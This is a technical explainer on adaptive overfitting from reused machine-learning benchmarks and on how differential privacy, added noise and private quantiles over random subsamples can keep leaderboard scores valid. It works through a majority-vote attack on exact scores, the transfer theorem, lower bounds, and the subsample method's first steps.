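# Can differentially private subsampling keep scores valid on a reused AI benchmark?

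## What does a benchmark score estimate, and how does reuse spoil it?

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions, programming tasks or photographs to label, and a rule for marking the answers. Developers run their models on the items, and a model's score is its share of correct answers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the practice as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting developers do anything with the training set, and ranking the models on the test set.

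Good test sets are expensive to make, so people reuse them. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, mention hundreds of published results on one set of 50,000 images from the ImageNet benchmark, and they think that tuning and trial runs probably added thousands more evaluations. Each evaluation gives the developer a little information about the test items. A developer who keeps the changes that raised the score and drops the rest can end up with a model that does better on those items but no better on anything else.

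### What the number stands for

Nobody cares much how a model does on one particular list of 1,000 questions. The list matters because it stands in for all the other questions like it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit by supposing that the questions came at random from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. Write P for that distribution and ℓ(f, z) for the loss of model f on item z, a number between 0 and 1. (On a right-or-wrong item the loss is simply 0 for right and 1 for wrong.) The **population loss** is the model's expected loss on a fresh item from P:

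L_P(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)], with z drawn from P.

The **test loss** is the model's average loss on the n items that the benchmark actually contains:

L_S(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f, zᵢ).

Blum and Hardt (2015) call the same pair "true loss" and "empirical loss" in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions. For right-or-wrong items, accuracy is one minus the loss, so a test loss of 0.2 appears on the leaderboard as 80%. A score is valid if it lies close to the population value.

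The super-population is an idealisation, because benchmark makers usually write their questions or collect them from exams and code repositories rather than sampling them at random. Validity in this sense concerns only fresh items from the same source, so a score can be valid even if the benchmark measures nothing useful.

Even for an honest developer, the two losses differ by chance, depending on which items were drawn. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, which for right-or-wrong items is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. On 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for a score of 80% and 1.6 points for a score of 50%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score, so for the score of 80% it runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

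The formula assumes that the items are independent, which can be badly wrong. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that standard errors that accounted for this grouping were three times as large as those that ignored it. Scores also vary because language models usually answer with some randomness. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, that randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance. Asking each question several times reduces this part of the variance but not the part that comes from the choice of items. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, most of the literature treats the score as a deterministic measurement and reports it without an error bar.

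### Fixed models and adaptive ones

This arithmetic assumes that the model does not depend on the test items. Developers normally arrange this with a held-out test set, which they keep out of training and use only to measure the finished model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that because the model is independent of the held-out data, its accuracy on that data gives a valid estimate and confidence interval for its accuracy on the population.

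How far off can such an estimate be? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives an answer for any model that existed before anyone drew the items:

Pr[ |L_S(f) − L_P(f)| > τ ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2τ²n).

The gap between one model's test score and its population value is **sampling error**. With n = 1,000, this error is within 4.3 points at least 95% of the time. This bound is looser than the one based on the standard error, which is 3.1 points at worst, but it extends easily to many models at once.

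If someone scores k models and reports the winner, the winner's score is biased upward, even if all k models existed before the test set was drawn, because winning depends partly on luck. This effect, called **selection**, is rather mild. A bound that covers all k models is obtained by multiplying the right-hand side of Hoeffding's bound by k. The error then grows like √(log k / n), so for 100 models the 95% margin rises from 4.3 points to 6.4. Dwork and colleagues regard the correction as easy, provided that the full list of models is known and independent of the test set.

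In a real sequence of submissions there is no such list. An **adaptive submission** is a model that somebody chose or altered in response to scores already released from the same test items. Blum and Hardt write this as a rule A that maps the whole history to the next model:

f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}),

where R₁ is the score that the leaderboard returned for f₁, and so on. The scores depend on the test items, so f_t depends on them too, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. **Adaptive overfitting** is the gap between test loss and population loss that opens up in this way. Feldman and colleagues put the worst case at order √(k/n), against √(log k / n) for fixed models. They call the difference an exponential loss in k, which sounds dramatic, but a small example bears it out.

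### One hundred guessers and a vote

The example needs no machine learning at all. It is a variant of an attack that Blum and Hardt devised against competition leaderboards.

Suppose 100 guessers take a benchmark of 1,000 items, each with two possible answers. Each guesser has a fixed answer to every possible item, chosen by coin flip, so its true accuracy is 50%. The guessers' benchmark scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points, so one guesser might get 52% and another 47%.

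Next, we reverse every guesser that scored below 50%, changing each A to B and each B to A. The guesser that scored 47% now scores 53%. Then we build and submit one more model, which answers each item by a majority vote of all 100 guessers, with a coin flip to settle ties.

Its expected score follows in four steps.

1. After the reversals, a guesser's lead over 50% is the absolute value of its original deviation. For a normal distribution the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), about 0.8, standard deviations. The average lead is therefore 0.8 × 1.58 = 1.26 points, and on any given test item a guesser is right with probability 0.5126.
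2. On a given item the guessers are right or wrong independently of one another, since each has its own coin flips and the decision to reverse it used only its own score. Out of 100 votes, the expected number of correct ones is 51.26, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) = 5.
3. The expected surplus of 1.26 correct votes amounts to 0.25 standard deviations. In general the surplus is 0.8 × √(k/n) standard deviations, here 0.8 × √(100/1,000).
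4. A normal variable whose mean lies 0.25 standard deviations above the threshold clears it with probability 0.60.

The vote scores about 60% on the test items. It scores 50% on fresh items, because the choice of which guessers to reverse carries no information about the correct answers to those items. The ten-point gap is adaptive overfitting, and it took 101 submissions, only the last of which was adaptive.

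For comparison, take the best single guesser among the original 100. The largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here means a score of about 54%. The same two calculations for other numbers of guessers, still on 1,000 items, show how quickly selection and adaptive overfitting part company:

| Guessers | Best single guesser | Majority vote after reversals | True accuracy of either |
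|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

If the voting model had been written down before anyone saw any scores, Hoeffding's inequality would have put the chance of a ten-point error at about four in a billion. The attack routinely produces errors that large. The vote depends on 100 yes-or-no decisions, one for each guesser, so before the scores arrive the final model could be any of 2¹⁰⁰ models. Covering all of them requires multiplying Hoeffding's bound by 2¹⁰⁰ instead of 100, and because the logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is proportional to 100, log k is replaced by a term proportional to k. The 95% margin for the final submission grows from 6.4 points to about 19, which is wide enough to include an overshoot of ten.

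Variants of the attack give similar figures. Smith and Ullman's course slides, *Adaptive Data Analysis* (2025), use the same sizes, weight each guesser by how far its score is from 50%, and report an overstatement of about 0.10. The original attack by Blum and Hardt keeps only the guessers that did no worse than chance. This leaves about 50 voters, for which the formula in step 3 gives roughly 57%. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 labels. The final submission scored much better than chance on those labels but close to chance on the other 8,000.

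Keeping the items secret doesn't stop this, because the attacker never needs to see them. Rounding the scores doesn't stop it either, at least not at any precision that leaderboard operators would want to use. Blum and Hardt prove that the √(k/n) growth persists as long as each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 items.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, built a less artificial version of the guessers from real language models. In place of each guesser, they used a router that sends each prompt to one of two models according to a random rule. After trying a few thousand routers or more, they combined the ones with favourable feedback into a final router by majority vote. The final router often ranked first on the items that had supplied the feedback, but it did not rank first in any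 trial on items that Allouah and Duchi had held back.

This is still a worst case, partly because each item has only two choices. Feldman and colleagues show that the number of submissions an attacker needs for a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. The attacker is also an unusual developer, who exploits every fluctuation without trying to build a better model. Ordinary development presumably falls between picking the best of a fixed list and running the vote.

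*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known code releases that openly use the test set to choose a model's settings, then report the score on that same data. For instance, the official PyTorch training example for ImageNet checks the test score after every pass through the training data and keeps the version that scored highest. The paper defines "adaptive overfitting" as the accuracy gained by tuning on the test set instead of on separate data. Each run in its experiments picks the best of 30 configurations drawn at random beforehand, which is closer to the best-guesser column of the table than to the vote.

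Sampling error, selection and adaptive overfitting can all arise on items that no model was trained on. Contamination, by contrast, means that a model's training data included test items or answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found this in base models that reproduce whole questions with their reference answers.

### Limiting the influence of a single item

The vote works because every exact score contains a little information about every item's answer, and this information adds up over 100 scores. One remedy is to limit how much any single item can affect what the benchmark publishes. Differential privacy is a precise way to state such a limit. Computer scientists developed it for data about people, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) applied it to the problem of reuse in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

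Call two test sets **neighbouring** if they have the same size and differ in exactly one item. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a test set and publishes something: a score, a ranking, a yes or a no. M is **(ε, δ)-differentially private** if, for every pair of neighbouring test sets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The probabilities here come only from the randomness inside M.

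Suppose δ is zero and, with the current items, the benchmark's server would announce "above 80%" for a certain model half the time. If ε = 0.1, replacing one item must leave the probability of that announcement between 45.2% and 54.8%. The lower limit is 50% divided by e^ε, which is about 1.105, and the upper limit comes from applying the same inequality to the opposite announcement. At ε = 0.01 the range narrows to between 49.5% and 50.5%. At ε = 1 it runs from 18% to 82%, so a single item could matter a good deal.

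The δ allows for rare failures and has to be much smaller than 1/n. A procedure that published one random item with its answer would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though nobody would call it private.

An exact test score cannot meet this standard for any finite ε. If replacing one item moves the score from 80.0% to 80.1%, the output "80.0%" has probability 1 on one test set and 0 on its neighbour. The procedure therefore has to add randomness, and how much depends on the statistic's **sensitivity**, the most that replacing one item can change it. For an average of n losses between 0 and 1, the sensitivity is 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points on 1,000 items. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the scale is one percentage point and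 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, slightly less than the sampling error of a score near 50%. That much noise seems tolerable for a single score.

Privacy losses add up as more scores are released from the same test set. By a property called **composition**, if one release is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and another, from the same items, is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, then the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. Dwork and colleagues stress that composition still holds when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. Without that, differential privacy would be of little use for adaptive submissions. Composition lets an organiser set a **privacy budget**, a total loss for everything ever released from one test set, and divide it among the releases.

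Publishing many scores quickly uses up the privacy budget. A hundred scores at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit at all. If a total of ε = 1 is spread over the hundred scores instead, each gets ε = 0.01 and noise of 14 points, which is too much for a leaderboard. With sharper accounting, which permits a small positive δ, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases while each ε is small. This helps a lot, but an organiser who wants to publish more scores must still accept noisier ones or a weaker guarantee.

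Differential privacy is used here to keep scores valid, and secrecy is only the means. If a leaderboard reveals that the answer to item 417 is B, the harm comes when that answer is used in the next submission and raises its score without any gain in skill. Dwork and colleagues proved that a model chosen through sufficiently private releases will, with high probability, do about as well on fresh items as on the test items. In Smith and Ullman's slides, with 1,000 items and 100 submissions, adding a suitable amount of random noise to each score reduces the overstatement from about 0.10 to about 0.06. The remaining six points are still a lot on a leaderboard where rivals may be one point apart.

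The simplest way to estimate a loss privately is to add noise to the average, but there are more elaborate methods. In *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time*, published in May 2026, Brown, Linder and colleagues (2026) present a method that computes a statistic on many random subsamples of a dataset and then uses the quantiles of the results to make a private release. The applications they work out include estimating a loss. They evaluate the method by how much data and computing time it needs for one accurate private estimate, whereas a benchmark has to return scores repeatedly to developers who act on each one. Can a method designed to estimate a loss privately keep those scores valid?

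## Why does limiting what scores reveal about items prevent overfitting?

The **transfer theorem** connects differential privacy with valid scores. Suppose a server scores a series of submissions on one test set, each published score is close to the model's exact test loss, and the whole series of scores is differentially private. Then, with high probability, each published score is also close to the model's population loss. This holds however the developers choose their submissions, even if they try to fool the server.

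Scores must both match the test losses closely and reveal little about individual items. Exact scores meet only the first condition, and they let the majority vote of 100 guessers score 60% when its true accuracy is 50%. A server that returns "50%" for every submission is perfectly private, but its scores give no information about the submissions.

Dwork and colleagues proved the first version of the theorem. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues proved a stronger version more simply in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). For small α, if all the scores are within α of the test losses except with probability αβ, and the series is (α, αβ)-differentially private, then all the scores are within a constant multiple of α of the population losses, except with probability of order β. The same α limits both the error on the test set and the privacy loss ε, so an organiser who wants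 scores valid to within a few percentage points needs a total ε of a few hundredths at most.

### The developer as part of the computation

A theorem can cover developers whose strategy nobody knows because of a property of differential privacy called **post-processing**. Anything computed from a private result, without looking at the data again, is just as private as that result. A developer who sees only the published scores is doing such a computation, so the next model is also a private output of the test set. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the server and the developer as one algorithm that takes in a test set and returns a model.

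Statisticians had long known that stable procedures, whose results barely change when one data point changes, tend not to overfit. The older definitions of stability fail when a developer reacts to earlier scores. Exact scores of 80.0% and 80.1% are nearly the same, but a developer could submit entirely different models depending on the last digit. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that each stage of a server may be stable while the overall process is not, because the analyst's choices are now part of that process. Differential privacy limits how much changing one data point can change the probabilities of outputs, and no reaction to those outputs can increase that change.

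### Swapping one item for a fresh one

The main step of the proof is a short calculation. Let f be a model that a developer submits after seeing differentially private scores from the test set S, and let ε and δ describe the total privacy loss of those scores.

1. Pick one test item zᵢ. It helped to determine the scores that shaped f, so f may do better on it than on a fresh item.
2. Draw a fresh item z′ from the population, put it in the place of zᵢ, and imagine running the whole history again. The result is some model f′. The two test sets are neighbouring, so privacy limits how far the distribution of f′ can differ from that of f. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, the limit on probabilities carries over to expected losses: E[ℓ(f′, zᵢ)] ≤ e^ε · E[ℓ(f, zᵢ)] + δ.
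3. Nothing that shaped f′ depended on zᵢ, so zᵢ is a fresh item for f′. The left-hand side is therefore the expected population loss of f′. This equals the expected population loss of f, since both models come from test sets with the same distribution.
4. Average over all n items. The loss of f on zᵢ becomes its test loss, which gives

E[L_P(f)] ≤ e^ε · E[L_S(f)] + δ.

The same argument works in the other direction, and together the two inequalities keep the expected test loss and the expected population loss within e^ε − 1 + δ of each other. With a negligible δ, this limit is 1.0 percentage point for ε = 0.01 and 5.1 points for ε = 0.05. The inequality in step 4 is a little tighter for good models. If the expected test loss is 0.2 and ε is 0.05, the expected population loss can be only about one point higher.

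### From the average case to nearly every case

A limit on the average gap still allows a rare large gap, such as 40 points in one competition out of a hundred. The full theorem rules this out too, and there are several ways to prove it.

In a thought experiment, Bassily and colleagues suppose that a server has probability β of publishing at least one badly wrong score during a competition. They then imagine about 1/β copies of the competition, each with its own independent test set, and a monitor who knows the true population losses and picks the score with the largest error from all the copies. The monitor's choice is as private as a single competition, because replacing one item affects only one copy. But with so many copies, a badly wrong score would turn up quite often, so the monitor would regularly find a model whose test loss and population loss are far apart. A version of the swapping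 argument for several test sets rules this out, so β must be smaller than supposed.

Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) give a shorter argument in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*. Suppose that after the last score is published, we discard the test set and draw a new one from the posterior distribution, which weights every possible test set by its probability given the published scores. The new test set and the scores have the same joint distribution as the old test set and the scores. Since the scores are close to the losses on the old set, they must also be close to the losses on the new one, even though the server fixed them before the redraw. That can happen reliably only if each score was already close to the average loss over the posterior.

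Privacy supplies the other half of the argument. If replacing an item barely changes the probabilities of the scores, then seeing the scores barely changes the probabilities of what the item is. The posterior average must therefore lie close to the population loss. Suppose all scores are within α of the test losses except with probability β. Adding the two distances gives, for every score at once,

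|published score − population loss| ≤ α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d,

except with probability β/c + δ/d. (Here "score" means the published loss.) The margins c and d can be any positive numbers, and both can be small if β and δ are tiny.

### Noise, and where the square root comes from

The simplest private server adds fresh Laplace or Gaussian noise to the average loss of each submission. Gaussian noise is more convenient for a long series of submissions, and the organiser only has to choose its standard deviation σ.

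To see how σ must depend on the number of submissions k, we can measure how much more likely a published score is under one of two neighbouring test sets than under the other. The natural measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the score's probability densities under the two sets. If the exact scores differ by the full 1/n, this logarithm is normally distributed with mean 1/(2n²σ²) and standard deviation 1/(nσ). Because of the noise, some scores are more likely under the neighbour than under the true test set.

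Over k scores, the logarithms add up to a total with mean k/(2n²σ²) and standard deviation √k/(nσ). The standard deviation grows with √k rather than k because evidence in opposite directions partly cancels. When the total is small enough to give useful privacy, the mean is much smaller than the standard deviation, so the total ε is of order √k/(nσ), times a factor that depends on δ.

Let τ be the largest error that the organiser will accept. The noise is itself an error, so σ cannot be much larger than τ. The privacy loss has to stay below about τ as well, because of the term e^ε − 1. Setting σ near τ turns this into √k/(nτ) ≤ τ, or

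n ≥ √k / τ²,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The alternatives compare as follows, again ignoring such factors:

| How the organiser scores k submissions | Test items needed for error τ |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, all models fixed in advance | log k / τ² |
| Exact scores, adaptive submissions, fresh items each time | k / τ² |
| Exact scores, adaptive submissions, the same items | k / τ² |
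| Scores with Gaussian noise, adaptive submissions, the same items | √k / τ² |

Adding noise to the scores lets a benchmark handle a hundred times as many submissions with only ten times as many items. Using fresh items for each submission would take a hundred times as many, and reusing items with exact scores would take at least that many in the worst case. Constant factors also matter in practice. Jung and colleagues point out that under earlier proofs, the noisy method beat fresh items only on enormous datasets. Their own proof considerably lowers the dataset size at which it does so.

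Gaussian noise adds slightly more error than necessary when all k scores must be accurate, because it has no upper limit and the largest of k errors grows like √(log k) standard deviations. Earlier refinements had reduced this factor to √(log log log k). Dagan and Kur (2020), in *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*, removed it with noise that never exceeds a fixed limit R. Cutting off a Gaussian at R does not achieve this, because near a sharp cut-off, shifting the exact score by 1/n makes some outputs possible on one test set and impossible on its neighbour.

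Their noise instead has a density that fades smoothly to zero at both ends. One version is proportional to exp(−1/(1 − x²)²), where x is the noise divided by R. Every score therefore lies within R of the test loss, with R of order √(k · log(1/δ))/(nε). No private method can guarantee a smaller order of error. The required number of items becomes √(k · log(1/(τβ)))/τ², up to a constant, where β is the probability of failure, so it still grows with the square root of k. Dagan and Kur calculate that in a standard setting the method answers about twice as many queries as Gaussian noise.

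Some series of submissions need fewer items than the worst case. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) replaces √k with the γ₂ norm of the queries, which measures how varied they are and never exceeds √k. For k copies of one model, the norm is at most 1. Rival models often fail on the same items, so a real leaderboard may need fewer items than the general formula gives.

The number of rounds can matter more than the number of submissions. Dwork and colleagues describe a method that needs only about r · log k/τ² items if the k submissions come in r batches and developers react only between batches. The majority vote has just two rounds, the 100 guessers and then the vote, so by this count defending against it takes few items. On a public leaderboard, however, developers may react to every score before submitting again, so r can be as large as k. Even two rounds can allow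 unlimited overfitting if the server publishes exact values. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) notes that a single answer of infinite precision can encode the whole dataset.

### The majority vote against a noisy server

Suppose the server adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points to each of the 100 guessers' scores on the 1,000 items. The exact scores have a standard deviation of 1.58 points around 50%, so the noisy scores the attacker sees have a standard deviation of √(1.58² + 2.7²) = 3.13 points. Some guessers whose exact scores are above 50% now appear below it, and the attacker reverses them by mistake.

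The reversals reduce the average lead from 1.26 points to 1.26 × 1.58/3.13 = 0.64 points. On any one item, the 100 votes are then expected to include 0.64 more correct answers than an even split would, which is 0.13 standard deviations. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.55, and the vote's expected test score falls from about 60% to about 55%.

Halving the overfitting also makes scores noisier for honest developers. For a model near 50%, the published score now has a standard deviation of 3.1 points around the population value, about twice as much as before. The attacker can also undo the reduction by adding guessers. With the same noise, about 400 guessers bring the vote back to 60%. When the noise is large compared with the sampling error, the surplus measured in standard deviations is roughly 0.4 · √k/(nσ). The privacy loss depends on the same ratio, so here too σ must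 grow with √k to keep the attack from getting stronger.

At this noise level, the transfer theorem guarantees nothing. The formula that Jung and colleagues use for Gaussian noise gives ε ≈ 1.8 for the 100 scores, with δ = 0.00001. The term e^ε − 1 in the theorem's error bound is then about 5, but a score between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1. The theorem covers every possible strategy and its proof is somewhat loose, so an organiser needs much more noise (or many more items) to get the guarantee than to weaken this particular attack.

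### Could a cleverer server do much better?

For a fixed accuracy, the noisy server can score on the order of n² submissions, up to logarithmic factors. Some other server, private or not, might be able to score far more.

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries in general. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to order n², which is essentially what adding simple noise already achieves. Both results assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

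The proofs construct an attacker who works out which items are in the test set. The main tool is a fingerprinting code, which cryptographers invented to trace pirated films and software. The seller marks every copy differently, so that even if several pirates mix their copies, the result can be traced to at least one of them. In the attack, the hidden test items correspond to the pirates and the server's answers to the illegal copy. As long as the answers are accurate, the attacker can use them to identify one item after another. Once the attacker knows nearly all the items, they can easily submit a query on which those items are unrepresentative.

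How much the attacker needs to know depends on the server. Hardt and Ullman call a server "natural" if its answer depends only on the query's values on the server's own items, as an ordinary benchmark server's does. The attack needs no cryptography against natural servers, and it works even if they have unlimited computing power. It also works when the server's n items are drawn at random from a list of 2,000n, and the attacker knows the list but not which items were drawn. For a test set of 1,000 items, that list has two million.

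A less natural server that also knew the list could run each model on all two million items and answer perfectly. To prevent this, the general attack encrypts each query so that the server can evaluate it only on the items it holds. This requires the attacker to choose the data distribution and plant secret keys in it. The number of possible items must also grow faster than any fixed power of n. Otherwise, a large enough test set would resemble the whole population, and every query would be easy to answer.

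Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that a developer who designs the population already knows the distribution, and so has little reason to query a server that holds only a sample from it. In their model, one party creates the data, another submits the queries, and no information passes from the first to the second. The n² limit still holds, but the proof needs public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption than one-way functions, and they show that any efficient attack with the same structure as the known ones would require it.

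So we shouldn't expect a practical server to guarantee accurate scores for far more than n² submissions no matter what developers do. The bounds don't rule out servers that do better with ordinary developers, servers that publish less than a score for every submission, or very slow methods. Dwork and colleagues describe a slow method that can handle a number of queries nearly exponential in n, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible items, and there are far too many possible exam questions to go through.

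The dependence on accuracy is less settled. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) gives a general lower bound of √k/τ for an unlimited universe of items. The bound rises to √k/τ², the level that Gaussian noise attains, only for methods whose answers also stay close to the values on the full test set. At τ = 0.05, the two bounds differ by a factor of 20. Lyu and Talwar observe that a method that splits the data into subsets and combines them in a sophisticated way might give valid answers without meeting that condition. It is not known whether any such method needs fewer items.

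### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem depends on the statistic having low sensitivity. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues had guarantees for δ > 0 only when the private algorithm's output was a function of bounded range, such as a model's loss on each item. Bassily and colleagues extended them to any statistic, but their limit on the average gap grows with the sensitivity Δ:

average gap ≤ 2 · (e^ε − 1 + δ) · nΔ.

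For an average of losses between 0 and 1, Δ is 1/n and the last factor is 1. If the losses can reach 20, as they can when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the right answer, the factor is 20. An ε of 0.01 then permits an average gap of 0.4 instead of 0.02.

The bound is much weaker for some statistics, such as whether a model answers at least half the items correctly, coded as 1 or 0. Replacing one item can flip the answer, so Δ = 1 and the factor is n. With 1,000 items and ε = 0.01, the formula bounds the gap at 20, even though the gap can't exceed 1. A server may still be able to publish a private answer that is usually right about the test set, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee that the answer holds for fresh items.

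For a statistic that is not an average, the "population value" in the theorem is the statistic's expected value on a fresh test set of the same size. This may differ from the population loss, even if the statistic is meant to estimate that loss. A private estimate can therefore satisfy the theorem's guarantee and still be biased as a benchmark score.

The swapping argument also requires independent items. If a benchmark has ten questions about each passage, replacing one question leaves nine related ones in the test set, so the removed question is not fresh data for the resulting model. The organiser would have to treat the passage as the unit, so that n counts passages and privacy limits the influence of a whole passage. The developer must also have access to the items only through the private scores. If a model has seen some of the items in training, the post-processing step fails however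 much noise is added to the scores.

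## How does the method of private quantiles over subsamples estimate a loss?

Adding noise to an average loss works because the sensitivity of an average is known. For many other statistics, the sensitivity is large or nobody can work it out. Steinke and Steinke's *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) gives the example of training a machine learning model on the data and reporting its prediction for one fixed input. The training code is too complicated for anyone to say how far that prediction could move if one training example changed.

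Brown and colleagues designed their method for statistics like this. It treats the statistic as a black box, which it can run on any set of items but cannot look inside. The only requirement is that the statistic be **monotone**, meaning that adding an item never lowers it. The method builds on an older technique that doesn't require monotonicity but needs far more data.

### One result per block

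Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith introduced **subsample-and-aggregate** in 2007. It splits the items into separate blocks, computes the statistic on each block, and publishes a differentially private estimate of the centre of the results, such as a noisy average or median. Each item belongs to only one block, so replacing an item can change only one result, though it may change that result a lot.

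The simplest centre is the average. *Differentially Private Methods for Releasing Results of Stability Analyses* (2021) explains that averaging over M blocks divides the sensitivity by M. The published number then estimates the average of the block results, which may differ from the statistic on the full data. The block results also need known limits. *Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean* (2025) points out that poor limits add a lot of noise, and that there are usually few results to average because each block must be large enough to give a stable result.

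Brown and colleagues use a different centre for comparison with their own method. They cut the number line into short intervals, count how many block results fall into each, and publish the midpoint of an interval that a private procedure picks as the fullest. The noise in such a procedure amounts to roughly 1/ε blocks. For the right interval to stand out except with a tiny probability δ, the number of blocks has to be about

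k = (1/ε) · log(1/δ),

up to a constant. With δ at one in a million, k is about 14 for ε = 1 and about 138 for ε = 0.1.

If a non-private estimate needs N items to be reasonably accurate, subsample-and-aggregate with k blocks needs about N · k items, because the estimate from each block must be reasonably accurate by itself. A dataset of 1,000 items is ample for fitting a regression with 100 coefficients, but splitting it into 14 blocks leaves about 71 items in each, fewer than the number of coefficients. At ε = 0.1, each block has only seven items.

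### Larger subsets that overlap

Overlapping blocks could be larger, but a single item would then affect many results, and a noisy median would no longer hide its influence. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups found methods that avoid this problem, but all of these methods are slow.

Juanru Fang, Wei Dong and Ke Yi proposed the shifted inverse mechanism in 2022 for monotone statistics. For each candidate value y, it uses the number of items one would have to delete to bring the statistic down to y. Adding or deleting one item changes that number by at most one, even if it changes the statistic enormously, so a private method can safely use the number. *Counting Distinct Elements Under Person-Level Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that calculating it is NP-hard in general, so no fast general algorithm is known. Trying every way to delete 14 items out of 1,000 would mean checking about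 10³¹ subsets.

In *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions*, Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction to monotone statistics. They replace the statistic with its maximum over all large subsets of the data, which is monotone, and apply the 2022 mechanism to that. The error is at most the largest change that deleting about k items can make to the original statistic. If losses lie between 0 and 1, deleting 14 of 1,000 items moves the average loss by at most 14/986, or about 1.4 percentage points. Privacy then requires only about k extra items, instead of k times as many. However, the method needs on the order of nᵏ evaluations, and Linder and colleagues proved that no method with the same guarantees can do much better.

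Steinke and Steinke found a range of compromises. In their simplest example, the statistic is a yes-or-no answer. They split the data into k + 2 parts and compute the answer on every pair of parts. With k = 14 there are 16 parts and 120 pairs, and each pair contains 125 of 1,000 items, compared with about 71 per block if the data were split into 14 separate blocks. However, one item now affects 15 of the 120 answers. To publish a private answer, they find the smallest number of parts they would have to remove to eliminate every pair with a yes answer. This number is 0 if every answer is no and at least 15 if every answer is yes. One item can change it by at most one, so a little noise hides the item's effect without obscuring the answer.

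Counting those parts is the vertex cover problem, which is also NP-hard. Larger groupings of parts improve data efficiency but need many more evaluations and make the counting harder. Steinke and Steinke therefore limit how many times the statistic must be computed, but not the total running time.

### Random subsamples and a ladder of quantiles

Brown and colleagues return to monotone statistics and replace the exhaustive search with random sampling. Their method has five steps.

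1. Form a subsample by including each item independently with probability p. With 1,000 items and p = 0.2, a subsample has about 200 items.
2. Compute the statistic on the subsample. For a loss, this is the total loss on the included items divided by pn, the expected number of items.
3. Repeat this many times and sort the resulting values.
4. Read off a ladder of quantiles from the sorted list. The top rung is the largest value. For p = 0.2, the next rung is the value with 73% of the list at or below it, followed by 53%, 38%, 28% and so on, each percentage being 0.727 times the one above.
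5. Publish a private centre of the rungs.

The factor in step 4 is (1 − p)/(1 + p/2). The numerator comes from a limit on how much one item can matter, and the denominator allows for some sampling error. Nothing is private until the last step, so the ladder must stay on the server.

Step 5 resembles the usual problem of private quantiles, except that the list consists of values computed on subsamples. In work such as *Differentially Private Quantiles with Smaller Error* by Imola, Boninsegna and colleagues (2025), the list consists of the data points themselves, so replacing one point changes one entry. With p = 0.2, each benchmark item is in a fifth of the subsamples, so replacing it could change hundreds of thousands of entries in a list of a million.

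### How much one item can move the distribution

The solution depends on an argument about probabilities. Let Z and Z′ be neighbouring datasets that differ only in item j. Let F(v) be the probability that the statistic on a random subsample of Z is at most v, and let F′(v) be the same probability for Z′.

1. Consider the subsamples that leave out item j. Z and Z′ agree on all other items, so these subsamples contribute the same amount to F(v) and F′(v). Call this amount G.
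2. Now take a subsample of Z that includes item j and has a statistic of at most v. Delete item j from it. Because the statistic is monotone, it is still at most v, so the shortened subsample already counts towards G.
3. Including an item has probability p and leaving it out has probability 1 − p. The original subsample is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely as the shortened one. Adding up all such subsamples gives a contribution of at most G · p/(1 − p).
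4. Together, F(v) is at most G + G · p/(1 − p), which equals G/(1 − p). Since F′(v) is at least G, it follows that F(v) ≤ F′(v)/(1 − p).

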